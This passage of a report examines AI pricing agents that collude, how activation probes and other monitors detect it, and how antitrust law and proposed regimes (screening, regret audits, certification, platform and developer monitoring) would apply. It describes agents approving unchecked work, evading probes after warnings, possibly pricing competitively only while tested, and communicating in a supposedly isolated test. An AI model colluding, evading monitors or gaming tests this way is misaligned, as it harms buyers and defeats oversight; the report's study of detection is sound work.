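Rose and colleagues tried their probes on an environment from Shi and colleagues' *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). In it, two agents review each other's work over ten rounds, but a bug in the character limit stops them from sending enough material for a proper check, and they sometimes approve the work anyway. Of 480 episodes, the researchers classed 229 as collusive, and Claude Sonnet 5 found only two in which the agents' written explanations mentioned the collusion.

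Probes trained on instructed committees transferred only partly. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64. The other three methods, which rely on the agents' individual scores, reached AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

The labels are also open to doubt. Rose and colleagues counted an episode as collusive if at least one agent colluded, although their own definition requires a group. They acknowledge that the agents may just have shown poor judgement. When Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on episodes released by Shi and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89. Mohsin and Rahman attribute this to the agents discussing the collusion openly in their channel. The two studies used different episodes, and the count of two in 229 covered only the agents' justifications and reflections,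 so it doesn't show that text monitoring would fail.

A second test imitated the Hugging Face incident. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could find a request for help on a shared message board and post a solution. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted one. The methods had AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.74, but four positive cases are too few to rank the methods.

The closest evidence on tacit collusion between sellers comes from the pricing experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, where the agents exchanged no messages and were told only to maximise profit. The researchers compared activations from the 50 moments that most increased the agents' expected future profits with those from the 50 that most reduced them. From this comparison they derived a direction in the activations, which they used to push prices up or down. Activations therefore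 contain something that affects collusive pricing, but the researchers did not test whether this direction could be used to detect collusion.

Such a probe might also detect only that the seller is about to charge a high price, which anyone can see a moment later. To add information, it would have to distinguish a seller that keeps its price high because it expects retaliation from one that hasn't noticed that a price cut would be profitable. Training the probe would require examples of both, labelled by some other test, such as forced price cuts.

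### Agents that know about the probe

Colluding agents can be harder to catch when they know about a monitor, even if the monitor can still distinguish them from honest agents. Rose and colleagues report that *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations* (Das, Ponde and colleagues, 2026) tested NARCBench probes on colluders who knew they were being monitored. The probes still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but they could catch far fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

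A warning that lowers every agent's score can stop colluders from setting off the alarm, even if they still score as far above honest agents as before. Suppose honest agents score about 0, colluders score about 3 and the alarm threshold is 2. If a warning lowers every score by 1.5, colluders still score 3 points more than honest agents, but their score of about 1.5 is now below the threshold.

Mohsin and Rahman found the same pattern. Their probe caught 87 percent of collusion attempts by unsuspecting agents, 71 percent after a warning, and 55 percent when the researchers also told colluders to evade the probe. False alarms fell almost to zero, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost detection. An operator would need honest agents that had received the same warning to reset the threshold correctly. Training a model against the probe could produce much stronger evasion than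 warning it or telling it to evade.

### Who can record the activations

A company that runs all its own agents can record their activations, and so can the provider of a closed model, but an outside investigator who can only send prompts cannot. Measurement is hardest when rival sellers in a market use different providers, because no single party can record every agent's activations.

Combining records from different models is also difficult, since the same position in two models' activations may not mean the same thing. AcMAS keeps a separate average of normal activations for each model. Peak Suspicion and Deception Split need only one number per agent, so providers could in principle convert their scores to a common scale and share only the scores. Activation Alignment and Sorted Concatenation need the activations, so providers unwilling to share activations can't use these methods.

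One alternative is to develop a probe on an accessible model and adapt it to another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that lets the second model's owner run the monitor locally, without sharing the model or its data. The paper tested the method on single-model tasks such as detecting harmful content, where it performed unevenly on new data.

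A probe's threshold may not carry over to a new task, even on the same model. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committees to code review, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, but its false-positive rate rose from the intended 1 percent to 2.5 percent. Moving from code review to committees raised the rate to 4 percent. They could correct this using only honest conversations from the new task. Long histories may also cause trouble, since *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and conversations of many turns. A pricing agent that has watched its rivals for months would present both a new task and a long history.

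## What the law covers and what monitoring regimes could catch

A detector can show that sellers are coordinating without showing that any of them has broken the law. In the United States, the main prohibition is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read these terms as requiring some form of agreement. If each of the four sellers in the earlier example held its price at 2.05 only because it feared retaliation, buyers would lose as much as they would to a cartel charging the same price, but Section 1 would not apply.

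### Why US law requires an agreement

In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court said tacit collusion was "not in itself unlawful". It described tacit collusion as a process in which firms in a concentrated market reach prices above the competitive level by recognising their shared interests. Hartline and colleagues, who quote the ruling, note that the Court had earlier, in 1939 and 1946, found illegal collusion without evidence of an explicit agreement.

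Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained the reluctance to go further in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988). He found it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for interdependent pricing, though he did not think such pricing was desirable. A court can order rivals to stop meeting, but it can't sensibly order a shop to ignore how its neighbor will react. To order the four sellers to charge 1.33 instead, a judge would have to know their costs and the demand formula, and work out a new price whenever either changed.

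An agreement need not be written or spoken. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026) that plaintiffs can rely entirely on circumstantial evidence of a "meeting of minds". But they must show more than parallel prices, and lawyers call the additional evidence "plus factors". The court listed three main kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as rivals exchanging assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two kinds often add little, because fear of retaliation can produce both without any agreement.

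This limits the legal value of much of the technical evidence. A forced price cut or a regret audit can show that a seller gives up immediate profit because of how its rivals would respond. That is collusion under Harrington's definition, but a US court may consider it lawful interdependence. Evidence of contact between the sellers counts for more, so hidden signals may be the easiest of the three routes to prosecute once found, although they are the hardest to detect. A court would still have to decide whether a code that two agents invented can amount to an agreement between firms that knew nothing about it.

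Some US legal tools don't require proof of an agreement between firms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge "unfair methods of competition" by a single firm, and has used this power against Amazon over a pricing algorithm that it says was designed to induce rivals to raise their prices. This approach is harder to apply to a firm that only told its agent to maximise profit than to one that deliberately set out to lead prices up.

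### The European Union's concerted practice

European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The EU's Court of Justice defines a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without going as far as an agreement. Contact that reveals a rival's intentions can be enough, and a firm that stays in the market after receiving such information is presumed to have used it unless it proves otherwise.

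In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence against the presumption, such as regularly giving larger discounts. An authority therefore doesn't need to show that the agencies discussed the cap with one another.

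The EU rule still requires some direct or indirect contact. The EU's Court of Justice allows firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do, and it accepts parallel conduct as proof only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Pricing agents that watch each other's public prices would therefore probably escape liability in Europe too. The EU rule makes the most difference when something passes between the firms, such as a message or confidential data.

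### When rivals share a vendor

The two leading American cases concern hotels that bought pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. The plaintiffs alleged a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the competing hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. Without that agreement, each hotel has only a separate contract with the vendor.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), hotel guests in Las Vegas dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal and argued instead that the separate software licences had together raised prices. The court rejected this argument because the licences did not limit what a hotel could charge or reduce its incentive to compete. It compared the vendor to a market-research firm that several hotels hire, and held that using the same supplier is lawful even if each hotel knows its rivals use it too. The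 Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, objected that this reasoning would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny, although experts agree that such software can raise prices. The ruling is narrower than that. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court noted that such sharing might change its analysis. The court also left open whether a firm may give a vendor binding control over its prices.

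The Atlantic City guests in *Cornish-Adebiyi* did allege that the software vendor, Cendyn, pooled confidential data. According to their complaint, each casino-hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current room prices and occupancy, knowing that its rivals did the same. The software, they said, used all this data to recommend prices to each hotel. The hotels allegedly accepted the recommendations 90 percent of the time, and Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode its prices. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy allegedly fell by 8 percent while room revenue rose by about 22 percent.

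A district court dismissed the case for lack of a "rim", meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves, but the Third Circuit reversed that decision on July 29, 2026. It gave weight to the casino-hotels' unusually strong incentive to fill rooms, since guests also gamble, and cited a Cendyn executive's alleged advice to avoid a "race to the bottom". The court wrote that it could think of no explanation but collusion for the hotels' failure to cut prices. Other explanations are possible, such as higher costs, which would also raise prices and reduce occupancy. However, plaintiffs at this stage only have to show that an agreement is plausible, and the hotels can present those explanations later.

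The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), describes the Third Circuit's ruling as a break from the Ninth Circuit and the first federal appeals decision to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim past a motion to dismiss. But the two courts considered different allegations, and their rulings are largely compatible. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees courts converging on a rule that such claims can proceed if the vendor allegedly pooled competitors' confidential data and fail otherwise. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that the Third Circuit did not decide how Cendyn's software works or whether anyone broke the law.

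This emerging rule mostly doesn't cover independent agents. Suppose four competing shops each use the same language model, and all four copies set an opening price of 2.50, as Lee's Claude sellers did. The shops share a supplier, but they haven't agreed to follow its prices, and the model hasn't combined their private sales records. Their prices are similar because of the model's training, and neither appeals court was asked to consider similarity of that kind.

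US agencies have argued for a broader reading. In their view, as summarised by Arnold & Porter (2025), competitors who sign up after a vendor invites them to act together can establish an agreement, even if they never deal with one another directly. This would cover a vendor that advertised its software as a way to avoid price wars, but not four shops that bought a general-purpose model for ordinary reasons.

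### The RealPage settlement and the state laws

The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose rent-setting software Calder-Wang and Kim studied, also centred on confidential data. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) presents the settlement as a way to keep competitively sensitive information out of the software's rent calculations. A judge has since approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Fortune (2025) reported.

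Under the settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent, and may train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old, according to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*. Its models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state. According to ProPublica, RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for confidential data, and remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

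These terms address the vendor's role as a hub, but other causes of high rents could remain, such as demand models that ignore competitors, as in Baek and colleagues' simulations. The restriction on local effects could even make a demand model less accurate. The settlement also binds only RealPage, so other vendors would have to infer from it what the government considers unlawful.

California took a broader approach with AB 325, which came into force in January 2026. The law covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, whether or not the data is confidential. It bans using such a method as part of a conspiracy, and bans pressuring anyone to adopt the method's recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning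 Agents Justify Certification Requirements* cites the law as a sign of momentum towards stronger rules. But except in cases of coercion, plaintiffs must still show an agreement, so the law does not cover agents that coordinate without one.

New York's 2025 law covers only rental housing but goes further there. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from two or more landlords, so a case doesn't depend on finding a separate agreement among them. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it restricts free speech. Neither state's law would apply to a seller whose own agent monitors public prices and learns to punish price cuts.

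### What each monitoring regime would see

Since the law does not prohibit most tacit coordination, researchers have proposed ways to monitor for it or prevent it. The table compares five approaches, some of which would need new legislation.

| Regime | What it observes | Whom it binds | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market screening | Prices, bids and sometimes sales | Nobody, until an investigation starts | High prices with no competitive benchmark to compare them with |
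| Mandatory logs with regret audits | Each seller's prices, their probabilities, and sales | Sellers covered by the mandate | High prices that a plausible but wrong cost would justify |
| Certification before deployment | An agent's behaviour in test markets | Firms that deploy agents | Codes and conventions that appear only with particular partners |
| Platform rules | Activity on one marketplace | Sellers on that marketplace | Coordination through prices that everyone can see |
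| Monitoring by model developers | Prompts, reasoning and activations of their own models | Their own customers | Coordination with agents that run on other companies' models |

### Market screening

Authorities can screen public prices without new legislation or the sellers' cooperation. A screen measures the effects of coordination, so in principle it can detect coordination by any of the three routes. Its main weakness is false alarms, because most of the markets screened will have no coordination.

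Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 markets are collusive, and a screen flags 95 percent of the collusive markets and 5 percent of the innocent ones. It flags 95 collusive markets and 495 innocent ones, so only about 16 percent of its flags are right. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to just under 1 percent. And if half the collusive markets involved no agreement, only about 8 percent of the original flags would point to conduct that Section 1 prohibits.

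A second test could help a lot if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. If it had the same error rates, about 90 collusive markets and 25 innocent ones would still be flagged, so 78 percent of the flags would be correct. But two tests that both rely on prices are likely to make the same errors. For example, both might flag a price increase that was caused by rising costs. A follow-up test should use other evidence, such as the sellers' logs or an experiment on their software.

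Screening is also less useful as a starting point for prosecution when algorithms set the prices. Investigators who suspect a human cartel can search for emails and records of meetings. If the sellers' agents coordinated only by watching prices, a thorough search would find no such evidence, and the authority would have no case even though its screen had correctly detected coordination.

### Mandatory logs and regret audits

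A regret audit estimates how much more a seller could have earned by charging different prices. The result doesn't depend on how the seller chose its prices, so a seller that charges 2.50 can fail whether it chose that price because the number stands out or because of a hidden signal. The audit also offers an answer to Breyer's question about remedies, because a court could order a seller to keep using an algorithm that passes without having to name the right price.

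Hartline and colleagues argue that this fits the spirit of existing law, because the audit gives the seller the benefit of the doubt about anything the regulator can't see. Sellers could therefore keep prices high by ignoring information that would lead them to charge less, as well as by pricing as though their costs were higher than they are.

Even so, the audit would change the law considerably. Sellers currently have no duty to show that they are competing. A human manager may lawfully decide against a price cut because a rival would match it, but an algorithm that made the same decision could fail the audit. The audit would also have to treat staying out of a market as a choice, or it would miss firms that divide products between them, as the firms in Lin and colleagues' study did.

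### Certification before deployment

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* bases its call for certification on experiments in the two-seller market, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Two copies of a small, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model set prices for 300 periods. The researchers started them within 0.05 of the Nash price to see whether they would stay there or drift upwards. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

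| Instructions or intervention | Price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, with an explicit instruction to collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit, with a notice that behaviour is monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Maximise profit, with fines from a "warden" model | 1.64 | 0.39 |
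| Maximise profit, with activations pushed towards competition | 1.49 | 0.01 |

The agents told only to maximise profit gradually raised their prices and captured 44 percent of the possible gain from collusion. Telling agents to avoid collusion raised prices further. The paper concludes that tacit collusion persists despite this instruction, but the evidence is weak because the 95 percent confidence interval for Δ, about −0.10 to 0.47, includes zero. Two sellers that both held a price of 1.90 would have a Δ of almost 1, so the sellers told to avoid collusion must have been pricing erratically or far apart. The paper describes them as less rational and notes that both buyers and sellers were worse off.

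The same instructions worked better on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which suggests that the small model failed partly because it was confused. A regulator should therefore hesitate to adopt the paper's recommended presumption that every reasoning agent will collude by default. Even without that presumption, regulators have reason to test agents, because they can't rely on an instruction alone if it works well on one model and badly on another.

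The warden's fines also had little effect. They were usually a few percent of profit, whereas the enforcement program that worked for Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could take all of a firm's profit for a round. The two experiments used different markets and models, but the size of the penalty may explain much of the difference in results.

Only changing the model's activations brought prices close to the Nash level. The change also worked with three sellers, with prices up to ten times as high, and in larger models from the Qwen-3 family. It worked less well when only some sellers received it. The certifier would also have to make sure that a firm couldn't easily remove the change after the test.

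The paper sets out four principles for a certificate:

1. The tests should be secret and change often, so that developers can't train a model to pass them.
2. The tester should measure actual prices and profits, and require sensible pricing near the Nash level as well as a low Δ.
3. The agent should face copies of itself and many other opponents, including known colluders and known competitors.
4. The certificate should cover a fixed set of instructions, and lapse if the firm changes them or retrains the model.

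The requirement for sensible pricing is essential because without it, the agents that received Wikipedia's definition would pass with a Δ of 0.01 while charging more than the monopoly price. Testing against many opponents addresses Lee's finding that a model can behave very differently with different rivals. However, a real market may contain a combination that nobody tested, and a convention can take many rounds to develop. Two agents that share a secret code would also behave normally with every opponent that doesn't know it.

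Critics may doubt that results from such simple markets apply to real ones, where costs change and new rivals appear. The paper argues that this objection would rule out any simulation, and that real markets have features that make collusion easier, such as predictable seasons and stable sets of competitors. This argument is only partly convincing, because other features make collusion harder. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, adding sellers or letting a competitor enter and leave at random reduced collusion. A certificate is best treated as evidence about markets that resemble the test.

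### Platform rules on data and timing

A marketplace can control what its sellers see and when they may change prices. It also has a complete record of their actions, including failed offers that the public never sees. A marketplace would therefore suit the enforcement program of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which publishes its rules and penalties in advance. The program keeps a log whose entries cannot be changed or removed, with digital fingerprints that show which version of the rules was in force.

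Limiting how often sellers can change prices would not by itself prevent collusion. Suppose a marketplace lets its four sellers change prices only once a month, so a seller that cuts its price keeps the extra profit for a month before its rivals can respond. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, the monthly discount factor is about 0.996, far above the 0.56 needed to sustain collusion. Rivals would have to take almost 12 years to respond before impatience alone undermined the high price. Monthly changes would seriously hinder Q-learning in a live market, since 850,000 periods would take about 70,000 years. But they wouldn't stop a language model, which can start at a high price on the first day.

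Rules about the order of price changes involve a trade-off. If all sellers must post prices at the same moment, none can profit from knowing that a faster rival's software will follow its increases, which was the problem in Brown and MacKay's model. But simultaneous updates also helped sellers without memory keep prices high in the study by Conjeaud and colleagues.

Hiding rivals' prices would make it harder for sellers to punish each other, though sellers can usually look up any price that buyers can see. It could also backfire, because the sellers Wu and Zeevi studied needed each other's prices to reach the competitive level without constant experimentation. Restricting private data has fewer drawbacks, because sellers rarely need a rival's confidential sales figures to compete.

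A marketplace may also have little reason to enforce such rules. If it charges a percentage of sales, it earns about 20 percent more when the four sellers charge 2.05 than when they charge 1.33, because the higher price more than makes up for the lost customers. Competition from other marketplaces would reduce the incentive to tolerate high prices, but a regulator should not assume that a platform benefits from lower ones.

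### Monitoring by model developers

A developer that runs its own models can record their instructions, reasoning and activations, which no other monitor can fully do. It may also serve several competitors in one market and be able to compare their agents. It is therefore best placed to notice if its model always opens at the same high price, and could fix this for all its customers at once.

A developer can monitor only its own models. In Lee's markets with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers, Google and Anthropic would each have seen half of the sellers. Firms can also download open-weight models and run them privately, as the certification researchers did with DeepSeek's, which leaves the developer unable to monitor them at all. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow shared rules, and open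 environments with no central authority. Competing sellers on a marketplace belong to the second group. Sellers on their own websites belong to the third, where no developer can act for the whole market.

A developer that compared competing customers would also collect their confidential data in one place, the same practice that made the vendors in the hotel and rental cases suspect. It would have to keep its monitoring separate from anything that affects the agents' prices, or the monitoring itself could help them coordinate.

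Monitors also need to verify that agents cannot communicate, rather than rely on a system's design to isolate them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a supposedly isolated test had been communicating with one another.

### Cost, secrecy, gaming and liability

Market screening places almost no burden on innocent firms until it flags them, but regret audits require much more of sellers. Hartline and colleagues argue that an audited algorithm would perform almost as well as an unaudited one. That may be true for a large retailer, but a small shop may never produce enough data for the formal guarantee to apply. An authority could spare smaller firms by requiring audits only in concentrated markets, where coordination is easier to sustain.

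Firms have a stronger trade-secret objection to an auditor reading their code than to one auditing their logs, because logs needn't reveal how the algorithm works. But logs of costs and sales are sensitive too, and publishing them could help sellers collude by making secret price cuts easier to spot. Giving the auditor confidential access would therefore protect competition as well as trade secrets.

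The main weakness of any test before deployment is that an agent might recognise it and price competitively only until it passes. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* suggests using activation probes to detect whether the model has recognised a test, then pushing its activations in the opposite direction. The probes would make errors, and the intervention might itself change how the model behaves. Logs of real sales are harder to game because they record the prices buyers paid, but only if the firm can't falsify them or switch to an unlogged algorithm.

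The hardest disagreement is over who should be liable when nobody intended to collude. The same paper proposes treating the use of an uncertified reasoning agent as implying an intention to collude, and requiring the firm to show that its agent competes. Critics object that this holds software to a stricter standard than human managers, who may lawfully follow a rival's prices. The paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because it is hard to sustain and to prove, not because it is harmless, and that AI agents remove the difficulty of sustaining it.

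Breyer's reasoning supports part of this reply, because he also thought interdependent pricing was harmful and objected only to the lack of a workable remedy. But his reasoning doesn't justify presuming intent. A regulator could require tests or logs and penalise firms that fail to provide them, without claiming that those firms meant to collude. This would also be fairer to a firm whose agent reached high prices because it learned badly.

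Liability rules also affect whether firms look for problems. Hartline and colleagues cite Harrington's view that a vendor already breaks US law if it coordinates sellers on an algorithm that it knows will produce supracompetitive prices. A vendor that voluntarily tests its software may acquire that knowledge, while one that never tests can plead ignorance. Mandatory testing would remove this advantage of not testing. A regulator could also give firms a limited period to correct problems they find and report themselves, provided they had not instructed their agents to collude.
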